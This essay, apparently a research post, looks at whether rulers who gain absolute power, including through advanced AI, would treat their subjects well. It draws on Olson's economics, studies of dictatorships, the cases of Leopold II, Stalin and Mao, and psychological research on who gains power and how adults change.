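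Whether restraint pays depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose he can either collect 30 a year in taxes or seize everything his subjects own, which yields 200 once and leaves nothing to tax. If *p* is his chance of staying in power from each year to the next, his expected income from taxing is 30 this year, 30*p* next year, 30*p*² the year after, and so on, for a total of 30/(1 − *p*).

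If *p* is 0.5, the taxes are worth 30/0.5, or 60, so he plunders. If *p* is 0.95, they are worth 30/0.05, or 600, and he leaves his subjects their property. The two choices are worth the same to him when *p* is 0.85, which means he expects to rule for a little under seven years.

Security has made this ruler behave much better without changing his character. Even a ruler who cares about nobody will restrain himself if he expects to stay in power. A little goodwill would have improved his behavior much less. The insecure ruler gains 140 by plundering, so if his subjects lose 1,000, he will refuse only if his *a*, the weight he gives to their losses, is above 0.14, and few people care that much about strangers.

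His restraint comes from needing what his subjects produce. Suppose they become too poor or too few to pay more than 5 a year, but he could get 200 by driving them out and selling their land. Even if his *p* is 0.95, the taxes are now worth only 100, so he takes the land. A ruler served by a superintelligent AI might need nothing from his subjects, and then he would have no reason of this kind to leave them anything.

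A secure ruler of this sort also does not treat people well by ordinary standards. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle and keeps the wolves away. The ruler sets taxes at the rate that brings in the most money, however much this harms everyone else. If that rate is one third, collecting the last dollar shrinks the country's income by three dollars. The ruler loses one dollar of that in other taxes, so he breaks even, and his subjects lose the other two.

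A majority of voters who controlled the same taxes would stop raising them sooner, even if they were just as selfish, because they also earn money in the economy they tax. Suppose they earn a third of the country's income, and collecting one more dollar in tax shrinks that income by three dollars. To gain that dollar, they lose a dollar in taxes and another in earnings. They therefore have more reason to look after the economy than a king does, however secure his throne. Olson adds that the king is also likely to spend what he takes on armies, prestige and more territory, which people always want more of.

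Olson thought that no absolute ruler could be perfectly secure. Any court or council strong enough to guarantee his position, or to install his heir, would also be strong enough to remove him. Without such a body, nobody can hold him to a promise to respect his subjects' property. Subjects who know this will invest less, even if the ruler means to keep his word.

### Growth under rulers who stay

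If Olson is right, countries should do better under dictators who are sure of their position. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden tested something similar in *The Dictator Effect* (2015), using records of leaders' time in office since the mid-twentieth century. They found that economic growth tended to be lower the longer a dictator had ruled, the reverse of what one might expect from Olson's argument.

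This does not refute Olson, whose argument depends on how many years a ruler has ahead of him. An 82-year-old president who has ruled for forty years has long been safe, but he has few years left to benefit from patience. Dictators who last may also be the ones with oil to sell, who depend less on their subjects' work. Still, the finding is discouraging for Herd. If rulers became better people as they grew used to safety, one would hope to see some sign of it in the countries they had ruled longest.

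Some dictators share power with a party, an army command or a legislature that can restrain them, and others rule alone or with a few friends. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a working paper, compares the two kinds across most of the world from 1960 to 2010. Under one common classification of governments, economies grew by an average of 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in dictatorships with working institutions and 1.37% under personal rule. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth each year leaves a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

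The exact size of the gap depends on how one classifies governments. But whenever dictatorships did worse than democracies, the dictatorships under personal rule accounted for the difference. These countries tended to have some combination of less private investment, worse public services and more conflict. Blattman and colleagues adjusted for each country's earlier economic history, but a country that is deteriorating in ways economists do not measure may also be more likely to come under personal rule.

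A personal ruler answers to fewer people, but he is not necessarily safer. With no party to protect him, he may expect a shorter reign than a party leader, and by Olson's argument he would then plunder more. So personal rule, like a mayor's last term, lacks both accountability and security, and we cannot tell from growth figures which lack did the damage.

### Repression and the threat of revolt

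Herd's explanation of cruelty fits repression better than it fits economic growth. In *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), a review of several decades of research, the political scientist Christian Davenport wrote that governments generally respond with force when people challenge them with strikes, protests or armed revolt. The pattern is so regular that he called it the Law of Coercive Responsiveness. Researchers have also found that leaders are more likely to use violence when their chances of staying in office are low.

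On this evidence, a government that nobody challenged would have much less reason to arrest people. But repression also deters challenges. If a dictator shoots everyone who attends a protest, there may be no protests the next year. Counting only arrests would then make his rule look mild, even though his subjects were as frightened as before.

Threat also cannot be the only cause of repression, since governments respond to it differently. Davenport reports that democracies generally repress less than other governments do, though they regularly face strikes and protests. A prime minister who had demonstrators shot would have to explain it to courts, newspapers and voters.

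In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured how much power individual dictators held personally and concluded that repression increases as dictators gain more of it. Blattman and colleagues write more cautiously that personal dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than those with strong institutions. Both claims can be true, since a ruler may become harsher as he gains personal control of a fairly mild regime and still be milder than the leaders of a brutal party elsewhere.

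A dictator who takes power from his colleagues leaves fewer people able to restrain him, but he also gives those colleagues a reason to get rid of him. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* notes that soldiers and officials have overthrown most of the dictators who fell, and crowds far fewer. A dictator's power over millions of ordinary people may therefore be quite safe while he worries about a dozen generals. Fear would explain why he arrests the generals' friends, but it does not explain well how he treats a village that could never threaten him.

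### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908, he was also the sole ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium that he had persuaded other governments to recognise as his. He never visited it. Because the same man ruled both countries, differences in character between rulers cannot explain why he ruled them so differently.

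In Belgium, nothing King Leopold II ordered had force unless a minister who answered to parliament also signed it. During his reign, the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote, although some had more votes than others. In the Congo, his agents forced people to gather wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough of it, burned villages that refused, and cut off hands to prove they had not wasted their bullets. Nobody counted the dead, many of whom died of hunger and disease, and estimates run from about a million to more than ten million.

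The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by how many supporters Leopold needed. In Belgium he needed a great many, but in the Congo he needed only the men who ran his stations and his army. According to Bueno de Mesquita's theory, every leader wants to stay in power and looks after the people who keep him there. A leader who needs the support of a large part of the population can reward so many people only by giving them things that everyone shares, such as schools and safe streets. A leader who needs only a few officers can pay them off and neglect everyone else.

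Racism may partly explain why Leopold treated Africans so much worse than Belgians. It surely made the cruelty easier, and it led many Europeans to tolerate it. But Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997 with the support of a small circle, and he also grew enormously rich while its roads and hospitals fell apart. Mobutu did not kill on Leopold's scale, so the number of supporters a ruler needs probably does not explain everything.

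Leopold's good record in Belgium also shows more about the constraints on him than about his own character. Parliament and ministers made most of the reforms, and he deserves no credit for not having people flogged when he had no power to order it. His rule in the Congo is better evidence of what he would do without those constraints.

Herd's opponent cousin_it cites Leopold to show that rulers treat people worse when they have more power over them. The hostage-taking in the Congo continued even after demand for rubber for tyres had made Leopold very rich, and he spent much of the money on monuments, palaces and greenhouses in Belgium. A defender of Herd could reply that Leopold was under financial pressure, but that was true only before the rubber boom. He had put his own fortune into the Congo, and by the early 1890s the venture was close to bankruptcy.

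Olson's argument explains why Leopold did not behave like a careful stationary bandit. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild points out that Leopold knew his rubber boom would end once newly planted trees in Asia and Latin America were old enough to tap, so he wanted as much wild rubber as possible before then. His power over the Congolese was secure because they could not remove him, but his rubber profits were temporary, so he exploited people without regard for their survival.

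Outsiders finally stopped Leopold II. Missionaries, a British consul and a former shipping clerk named E. D. Morel published what was happening in the Congo, and in 1908 the Belgian state took it from him. Forced labour continued, but the worst of the violence declined under a government that had to answer questions about it.

### Why Stalin killed so many people

By 1937, Joseph Stalin had defeated all his rivals in the Soviet Communist Party. He then began the Great Terror. In two years, the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions. Some of the victims were generals and party leaders who might conceivably have plotted against him. Far more were former rich peasants, priests, petty criminals and members of minorities such as Poles. Moscow gave each region a quota of people to shoot, and local police chiefs often asked for a larger one and got it.

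Historians disagree about how much of this came from fear. Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the enemy from inside the country. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest colleague, still defended the terror on these grounds in his old age. In *The Great Fear* (2016), James Harris argues that Stalin's spies and policemen misled him with constant reports of conspiracies. Police tortured suspects into naming accomplices, and the confessions seemed to prove the danger was even greater than Stalin had thought.

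If so, fear and bad information made each other worse, and a Stalin who felt safe might have killed far fewer people. But few rulers have had less to fear from their colleagues. Stephen Kotkin, in the second volume of his biography of Stalin (2017), stresses that nobody could unseat him. Such a ruler would benefit from security only if someone convinced him that he had it, and Stalin tended to suspect people who told him not to worry.

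Ideology influenced whom Stalin feared. Communist doctrine held that the old ruling classes would never accept defeat, so a mill owner's son could look like an enemy whatever he did. Impunity explains why nobody stopped the killing, though not why Stalin wanted it. In a country with independent courts or a free press, his suspicions would have led to far fewer deaths. The mass operations ended when he ordered them to in November 1938, which shows how completely they had depended on him.

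### Mao and the harvest that did not exist

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China rich within a few years. The government moved peasants into huge communes, took many of them away from the fields to make steel, and ordered the rest to follow farming methods that did not work. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was about 200 million.

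The false reports killed people because the state calculated its share of the grain from the reported harvest. Suppose a village grew 100 tonnes and its leaders reported 190. If the state took 30% of the reported figure, it collected 57 tonnes and left the village with 43, instead of the 70 it would have kept under an honest report. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that more people died in places that produced more food per person. They blame a system that took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when harvests were worse than planned.

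Estimates of the number who died in the Great Leap Forward famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. Mao wanted to make China rich and powerful, not to starve its people, and at first he seems to have believed many of the inflated harvest reports.

But the officials lied because they were afraid of him and of their own superiors. Blattman and colleagues call this the "dictator's dilemma", in which people who fear punishment withhold information a ruler needs. Mencius had noticed the same thing about ministers and kings. Making the ruler more secure does not solve the problem, because it comes from his subordinates' fear. That fear may get worse if they know he will be in power for the rest of their lives.

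In July 1959, Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter that praised the aims of the Great Leap Forward but described its failures. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and started a campaign against anyone who shared his doubts. Officials went back to reporting good news and seizing grain. By China's own figures, the death rate rose from about 11 per thousand in 1957 to 25 in 1960, so most of the deaths came after Peng's warning.

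Fear may also have played a part in this. Peng had just returned from a tour of the Soviet bloc, whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was scornful of the communes, and Mao suspected a link between the two men. He told the other leaders that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. But Mao was also a proud man whose great project had failed in public, and he might have been furious with Peng even if his power had been perfectly secure.

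### Whether error killed more than malice

Stalin and Mao are the obvious counterexamples to the claim that most people have some goodwill. One defence of the claim is that even they did not want most of the deaths they caused, because their mistakes killed far more people than their cruelty did. Under both rulers, famine killed many more people than executions did.

For the Soviet Union, the defence fails if the state deliberately caused the famine of 1931 to 1933, which followed Stalin's decision to force peasants into collective farms. Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), estimate that the famine killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people. The Soviet authorities recorded about 800,000 executions for political crimes between 1921 and 1953, and more than 1.5 million deaths in labour camps. If the famine was an error, that error killed more people than the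 executions and camps combined.

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that the famine resulted from Stalin's brutal and badly mistaken policies, and that he did not intend it. Other historians, including Anne Applebaum in *Red Famine* (2017), think that by the end of 1932 he was using hunger as a weapon against Ukraine. His government cut off supplies to villages that missed their grain quotas. In January 1933, it barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, and it kept exporting grain.

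Robert Conquest, who had done much to persuade Western readers that the famine was a crime, later told Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not believe Stalin had inflicted it on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented the famine once he saw it coming, but put other interests ahead of feeding the starving.

The same distinction matters for China. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Frank Dikötter estimates that 45 million people died, which is among the highest estimates, and that at least 2.5 million of them, about one in eighteen, were beaten or tortured to death or summarily killed. Most of the others starved, but Dikötter does not regard their deaths as accidents, since local officials often withheld food from people who were too weak to work or had complained. He also quotes Mao as saying in 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill.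 Other scholars reply that Mao was talking about cancelling half of his industrial projects so that the rest could succeed.

More people died from error than from malice, if malice means wanting people to die. But for much of each famine, the ruler had been told people were starving and kept taking their grain. Under the simple rule, someone with a small positive *a* could do this. He would rather the peasants lived, but he cares much more about steel, exports or being right. Such a man might count as basically good by Herd's low standard, so Stalin and Mao are weaker counterexamples than they first appear.

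Governments that answer to voters have a better record of preventing famine. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and politicians who ignore it lose their jobs. Since independence in 1947, India has had no famine on the scale of China's.

But Sen also saw that voters and newspapers overlook deaths too ordinary to be news. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that poor food and medical care kept India's normal death rate so far above China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had in total. Mao's government had sent basic medicine to the villages, and Chinese people lived much longer by the end of his rule than at the start. An unaccountable ruler can do a great deal of good if he wants to, but his subjects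 can do very little about it when he puts something else first.

In January 1962, Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, told a meeting of 7,000 officials that the disaster of the Great Leap Forward had been partly the weather's fault but mostly the leaders' own. He and others had already begun to reverse the Leap's policies, and people were eating again. Mao gave way for the time being. He had seen Khrushchev denounce Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and many historians think he feared that Liu would do the same to him. Mao was in no danger of starving or of losing a battle, but his power could not guarantee what people would say about him after his death. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, Liu lost his offices and was denied proper medical treatment, and he died in custody in 1969.

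## Who ends up with power

Even if most people have some goodwill, those who gain absolute power may not be typical. Stalin and Mao both spent years in banned parties, civil war and struggles with their own comrades before they ruled a country. Few people would want such a life, and a gentler man might not have survived it.

Someone who reaches the top has usually wanted power enough to pursue it, been willing to do what the contest required, and won. Each step can change the share of dangerous people among those who remain. Suppose dangerous people are twice as likely as others to pursue power. Among those who pursue it, they are twice as likely to do whatever the contest requires, and among those who do, they are half as likely to win because others distrust them. They are then twice as likely as others to end up with power (2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2). If this ratio, *r*, is above 1, dangerous people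 are more common among the powerful than in the population, and if it is below 1, they are rarer.

### Nasty people at work

In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that selfish bullies get ahead. Students at American universities had filled in personality questionnaires before starting their careers. About 14 years later, the researchers asked 457 of them how much power they had in their organisations. In a second study of 214 others, the researchers also asked 540 co-workers.

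Disagreeable students did not gain more power than agreeable ones. On the same scale as a correlation, the link between disagreeableness and power was 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, and neither was clearly different from zero. Sociable, assertive students did gain more power, with a link of about 0.25 in both studies.

The second study suggests why being disagreeable made no difference to how much power people gained. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Disagreeable people had no advantage even in organisations with a harsh, combative culture.

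Anderson and colleagues also measured personality again at the end, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. This is mild evidence against the idea that power makes people worse. If it did, the powerful should have been nastier than their colleagues after fourteen years of promotions. But people may not notice that they have become nasty, or may not admit it.

For Herd, the result is only partly reassuring. The organisations did not favour disagreeable people, but they did not keep them out. The participants had also attended selective universities and mostly held ordinary jobs, where a bully's colleagues can complain or leave. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings are not directly about electoral politics, although he thinks toxic politicians may struggle to keep the allies they need.

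### Why a weak link can matter at the top

Psychopathy is a more worrying trait than ordinary disagreeableness. Landay, Harms and Credé combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (2019) and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role. The link with becoming a leader appeared almost only in men. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

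Landay and colleagues conclude that concern about psychopathic bosses may be overblown. That is reasonable for an office, but a weak link between psychopathy and power can have a larger effect among the extremely powerful. Suppose psychopathic tendencies and power both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is 0.1, which few people would notice at work, and the most psychopathic 1% of people are dangerous. About 1.9% of the most powerful 1% would then be dangerous. Among the most powerful one in a million, about 3.3% would be, more than triple the share in the whole population. Anderson and colleagues could not rule out a link of that size between disagreeableness and power, because plausible values for the correlation in their first study ranged from −0.04 to 0.14.

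The calculation assumes that the link is the same at every level, which may be wrong, because Landay and colleagues found slightly curved relationships. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms explain that some boldness may help a leader to make hard decisions, while too much recklessness and nastiness makes him worse at the job. But they also write that organisations are failing to screen out psychopathic men when they choose leaders.

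*Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better at leading, and that their extraversion could explain their rise. People who choose a leader for being confident and talkative may therefore choose a narcissist unintentionally.

### What an office offers

People seek a position for what they expect to get from it. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated in a game were more likely to want government jobs. According to an earlier draft (Hanna and Wang, 2014), 669 students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times, reported the numbers themselves, and collected more money for higher ones. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34% reported totals so high that fewer than 1% of honest players would reach them. Students who cheated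 were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

The game also predicted real misconduct. Among 165 government nurses, those who reported above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries. They asked 862 University of Copenhagen students to guess a die roll silently, look at the result, and then report their guess. Students did this 40 times and won money for each match. An honest player would expect about 7 matches, so a student who reported 20 had probably lied in about 40% of the rounds. On average, students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, and the others cheated 46% of the time.

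The Danish students who wanted to work in public administration also gave more to charity and cared less about pay. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different salaries, they found that higher government pay would attract more of the dishonest students. In India, some students may have hoped to earn extra money from bribes. Danish officials have chances to take bribes too, but few do, and their jobs pay less than private-sector jobs, so people who mainly want money tend to choose other work.

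Someone with absolute power can do almost anything, so a person has reason to seek it whether they want to end poverty or humiliate their enemies. We can therefore infer less about a person from their wanting absolute power than from their wanting a badly paid post in Copenhagen. But many kind people would not want to command everyone else, even for a good purpose, and few people who enjoy commanding would turn down absolute power.

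These studies measured which jobs students wanted, not who got them or reached senior positions. Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would not change the level of dishonesty. The Indian nurses, who already had government jobs, cheated much less than the students, but nurses and students differ in many other ways.

### Rulers who inherit

A king's eldest son can gain power without wanting it, fighting for it or having any particular talent. Hereditary monarchy is the closest history comes to giving people power at random. Herd has called hereditary monarchs the best historical parallel to a person whose AI gives him power over the world. He thinks many ruled fairly well and many others ruled very badly, often because their courtiers cared nothing for commoners and drew the monarchs into contests over status.

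Leopold II, who inherited the Belgian crown, shows that a ruler can do enormous harm without having fought for his throne. But he worked hard to acquire the Congo, and most hereditary kings did not try to get a private colony. He is also famous because his rule there was so terrible, so his case cannot show how often an heir with such power would behave that way.

Statistical studies avoid choosing only the famous cases, but they usually measure how countries fared, not how kind their rulers were. The economists Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2017) studied national leaders between 1874 and 2004 and found that economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, but only where leaders faced few constraints. This could be because heirs were less ruthless than men who had fought for power. Olson's argument explains the result equally well, because a king who expects his son to inherit the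 country has a reason not to ruin it.

Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer (2020) studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Royal families often married their cousins, and inbreeding made some heirs less able than others for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. States did better under abler monarchs, except where parliaments limited the monarch's power. So a lot depended on who inherited an unchecked throne. But ability is different from goodwill, and an able king might use his talents to conquer his neighbours.

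Heirs also differed from ordinary people. Their ancestors had often won the throne by force, and may have passed on some of the character that helped them do it. Courtiers flattered heirs from birth and taught them that they stood above everyone else. A kind heir would still suggest that inheriting power need not ruin a person, but a cruel heir's upbringing might explain his cruelty. Neither would show how a modern adult would behave after suddenly gaining the same power.

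Most monarchs were not secure either. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2011) examined the deaths of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered. In some dynasties, heirs also competed for the throne. Ottoman princes fought one another for it until the early seventeenth century, and when Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled.

Selecting rulers is dangerous mainly when the contest for power rewards ruthlessness, and a careful predecessor may choose a better ruler than hereditary succession would produce. Four Roman emperors in a row, from Trajan to Marcus Aurelius, came to power through adoption, and historians usually count them among the best. Marcus Aurelius then left the empire to his own son, Commodus, whom Roman writers describe as cruel and idle. They may have exaggerated, since they mostly sided with the senators Commodus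 had persecuted.

### Malevolent actors

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) makes the best-known argument that dangerous people tend to gain power. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits: sadism, psychopathy, narcissism, and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others without moral concern). They attribute such traits to dictators including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argue that malevolent people often rise to power because they crave it and may be better at getting it.

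Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous psychopaths are cunning and patient. Psychologists have often studied psychopaths in prison, where they mostly meet the impulsive ones who got caught. Someone with the same lack of feeling but good self-control may never see a therapist or a judge, and can easily lie on a questionnaire. If so, studies like the one by Landay and colleagues could underestimate how often such people succeed. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that people cannot fake, and suggest asking a candidate's former colleagues what the candidate is like.

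Their list of tyrants is weaker historical evidence than it looks. Estimating *r* would require knowing how many people without these traits also sought power and how often they won. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm, and that power may make leaders more malevolent. They also mention rulers who did relatively well with autocratic power, including Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the same party as Stalin. But Gorbachev rose in peacetime, long after Soviet leaders had stopped executing their defeated rivals.

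Althaus and others developed the account further in *What is malevolence* (2024), which defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing or fail to value it. By this definition, someone who doesn't care about others is malevolent even if he doesn't want them to suffer. Herd worries mainly about people who want others to suffer, so the two sides may differ in their estimates partly because they are counting different people.

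The 2024 essay puts the rates of psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at about 2% or more each. It also reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. That answer clearly expresses spite, but a respondent might have been thinking of someone like a violent former husband, and could still wish almost everyone else well.

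The essay adds that people with malevolent traits can also hold sincere moral beliefs, so a leader's devotion to a cause doesn't prove that he is safe. Althaus has since written about fanatical ideologies, whose followers are certain they are right, divide humanity into the sacred and the evil, and will use any means. A ruler with such beliefs might be dangerous without being unusually cruel by temperament, and a test for the four traits might miss him.

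### How many of the powerful are dangerous

If 1% of people are dangerous and they are *r* times as likely as others to gain power, their share among the powerful is 0.01*r* / (0.01*r* + 0.99). If *r* is 3, the share is 2.9%. The table also shows the results if 2% of people are dangerous, or 4.5%, which is Sanz-García and colleagues' estimate for psychopathy using looser criteria.

| Share of dangerous people in the population | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 30 |
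|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 23% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.8% | 17% | 38% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 12% | 32% | 59% |

Herd puts the share of dangerous people among those who might take control at 1% to 10%. If 1% of people in general are dangerous, the low end implies an *r* of 1, so power would not attract or favour them. The high end implies an *r* of 11. He has also guessed that about 5% of people in charge of advanced AI projects have more sadism than empathy, which implies an *r* of about 5.

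For people who rise by ordinary means, this range is reasonable and perhaps cautious. Anderson and colleagues found an *r* close to 1 for disagreeable people at work, and the bell-curve example gives about 3 for the most powerful one in a million. But the range depends heavily on who counts as dangerous. If indifferent people count, dangerous people could easily make up 4.5% of the population, and an *r* of only 3 would put their share of the powerful above Herd's upper limit.

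### Why an illegal seizure raises *r*

Althaus and Baumann point out that people who are reluctant to murder or betray others are at a great disadvantage where the law has broken down. Herd largely agrees, since he expects sadists and sociopaths to gain power in dictatorships. Tom Davidson raises the same concern when he compares takeovers by people with takeovers by AI.

An election gives a decent candidate a way to win without betraying anyone. A general who plans to seize power must lie to colleagues for months, break an oath and probably accept that people will die. Most people with strong scruples will never begin. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary generals would attempt it, but 1 in 50 dangerous ones would, and both kinds are equally likely to succeed. Then a dangerous general is 20 times as likely to seize power as an ordinary one (*r* = 20). If 1% of generals are dangerous, about 17% of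 those who seize power will be. If only 1 in 10,000 ordinary generals would attempt it, *r* is 200 and the share is 67%.

These numbers are invented. Some conspirators also have good reasons to break the law. In 1974, Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later. A decent person might also seize power because he fears that someone worse will do it first. The more often ordinary people act for such reasons, the lower *r* will be. But such reasons are easy to fake, and a man who means to keep absolute power will probably say he is only stopping someone worse.

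Conspirators also need accomplices who trust one another. The need for trust may hold back people known for treachery, much as a lack of generosity held back the disagreeable employees. It would give less protection if a plotter needed only a few helpers or could hide his character until he had won.

Selection probably favours the wish to dominate more than it favours cruelty. Suppose 20% of people strongly want to control others and are five times as likely as the rest to gain power. They would make up 56% of the powerful, even if sadists were no more common at the top than anywhere else. Most of them could be basically good by Herd's definition. In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders who wanted to dominate stopped holding back talented subordinates once their position was safe, but none of those subordinates was trying to live without a leader.

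## Whether people grow better over years of safety

Herd expects years of safety to repair most of the damage that the contest for power does. He thinks the values a ruler holds when taking control matter less than the values the ruler will reach after decades or centuries of thinking in safety. The best evidence comes from studies that follow people for years and from studies of the habits of mind that growth would require.

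### The steps from safety to better values

Suppose a general has seized a country and nobody can ever remove him. Over the first few years, he stops having his food checked for poison. He no longer depends on the estates he took from his enemies, so he has less need to believe that his enemies deserved to lose them. When a critic calls him a tyrant, he is secure enough to ask himself whether she is right. As he thinks about such questions, he notices that some of his beliefs contradict others, and he gives up the ones he cannot defend. Eventually he cares more about his subjects than he did when he took power.

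Herd expects security to improve a person in roughly this way, though he does not set it out as a sequence: fear fades, self-justification loses its purpose, the ruler can listen to criticism, his beliefs become more coherent, and his values improve. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. These numbers are invented, and people can also improve in other ways, but an explanation with several steps needs strong evidence for each of them.

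### How much adults change

Herd says people change much more over their lives than most of us suppose. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that he is right. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and the respondents put the five main personality traits that psychologists measure among the most stable. They then analysed surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, some of them for decades. In these surveys, personality changed about as much as self-esteem and satisfaction with life, and often more.

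Agreeableness, the trait closest to goodwill, was only 0.22 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15. If the trait follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen 90-year-old would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen 15-year-old about 56% of the time. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, angry or sad, fell by 0.40 standard deviations. So ordinary people grow calmer with age, as Herd's first step requires, but only slightly kinder. We cannot tell from these averages whether the people who calmed down most were the ones who became kinder.

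Agreeableness also fell in some years. Wright and colleagues added up the sizes of all its yearly changes, both rises and falls, and got 1.48 standard deviations. Since the net rise was 0.22, agreeableness rose by a total of about 0.85 in some years and fell by about 0.63 in others, though some of that movement is probably noise in the estimates. Openness to new ideas, which a ruler would need in order to revise his beliefs, fell by 0.54. Ageing may have caused part of this decline, and someone who stayed healthy might stay more curious.

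*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) combined studies tracking average traits in 242,542 people and also found that people tended to mature. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, rose throughout life, and by more than earlier research had suggested. Measures of harmful traits were less stable than measures of healthy ones, which offers some hope that bad rulers can change. But how people ranked relative to one another became more stable until young adulthood, and most rulers take power after that.

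An older summary, *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), found that agreeableness changed only in old age. Social dominance rose, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. In that research, social dominance means something like assertiveness and social confidence, not a desire to control people for its own sake. Its rise still counts somewhat against the hope that time will make powerful people gentler.

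Individuals can change much more than the average does. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared people's personalities in adolescence and fifty years later. The correlation between a person's standing on a trait at the two ages was only 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Someone two standard deviations below average at sixteen would be expected to be only about 0.6 standard deviations below average at sixty-six. This supports Herd's hope for bad people, but someone equally far above average at sixteen would also be expected to end up much closer to average. A person who comes to power at fifty would probably change less, because character is more settled by then.

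None of these studies isolated the effect of security, because the participants also worked, married, raised children and looked after their parents as they aged. Brent Roberts and colleagues suggested in 2005 that people mature largely because they take on roles in which others expect them to be reliable and considerate. A young father who gets up night after night for a crying baby, for example, may become more patient. If that explanation is right, a ruler who can hand every such duty to someone else would miss much of what makes ordinary people mature.

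### What a ruler has to justify

Herd thinks the Russian nobles who owned serfs had good reason to persuade themselves that serfdom was just, because they lived off it. A ruler who could have anything he wanted without taking it from anyone would not need such a belief to protect his income.

People also justify their actions to protect their opinion of themselves. In a small 1960 experiment, Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students read a harsh assessment to another student, who had done nothing to deserve it. Those who felt they had chosen to do this, and did not expect to meet him afterwards and take it back, came to like him less. They had no money or position at stake, so they seem to have lowered their opinion of him to feel better about having hurt him.

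The general in the example might have had a friend shot on his way to power. Safety does not make it easier for him to admit that the friend was innocent, and may make it harder, since he can no longer say that he had to do it to survive. He will also never have to face the friend's widow unless he wants to. A ruler who inherited his position, or gained it without hurting anyone, has less to justify and might find honesty easier.

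Herd acknowledges that people tend to double down on bad decisions and avoid those who raise painful questions, and he hopes that wise advice would counteract this.

### Whether powerful people take advice

Herd expects an absolute ruler to hear critics call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and almost certainly to ask himself whether they have a point. He says people grow in roughly this way, by hearing criticism when they are safe and have honest advisers.

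Psychologists can measure how much people listen to advice. Someone makes an estimate, hears an adviser's, and then gives a final answer. The weight he gives the advice is the distance he moved toward it divided by the distance between the two original estimates. Suppose a king thinks the harvest will be 300,000 tonnes, his minister says 200,000, and the king settles on 280,000. He has moved 20,000 out of a possible 100,000, which is a weight of 0.2. If the true figure is 210,000, he is wrong by 70,000 tonnes. If he had averaged the two estimates, he would have been wrong by 40,000.

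*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice. In one study, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how much they took advice. In others, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful. Power seemed to reduce advice taking mainly by making people more confident in their own judgment. In the fourth study, the more powerful people also gave less accurate final answers.

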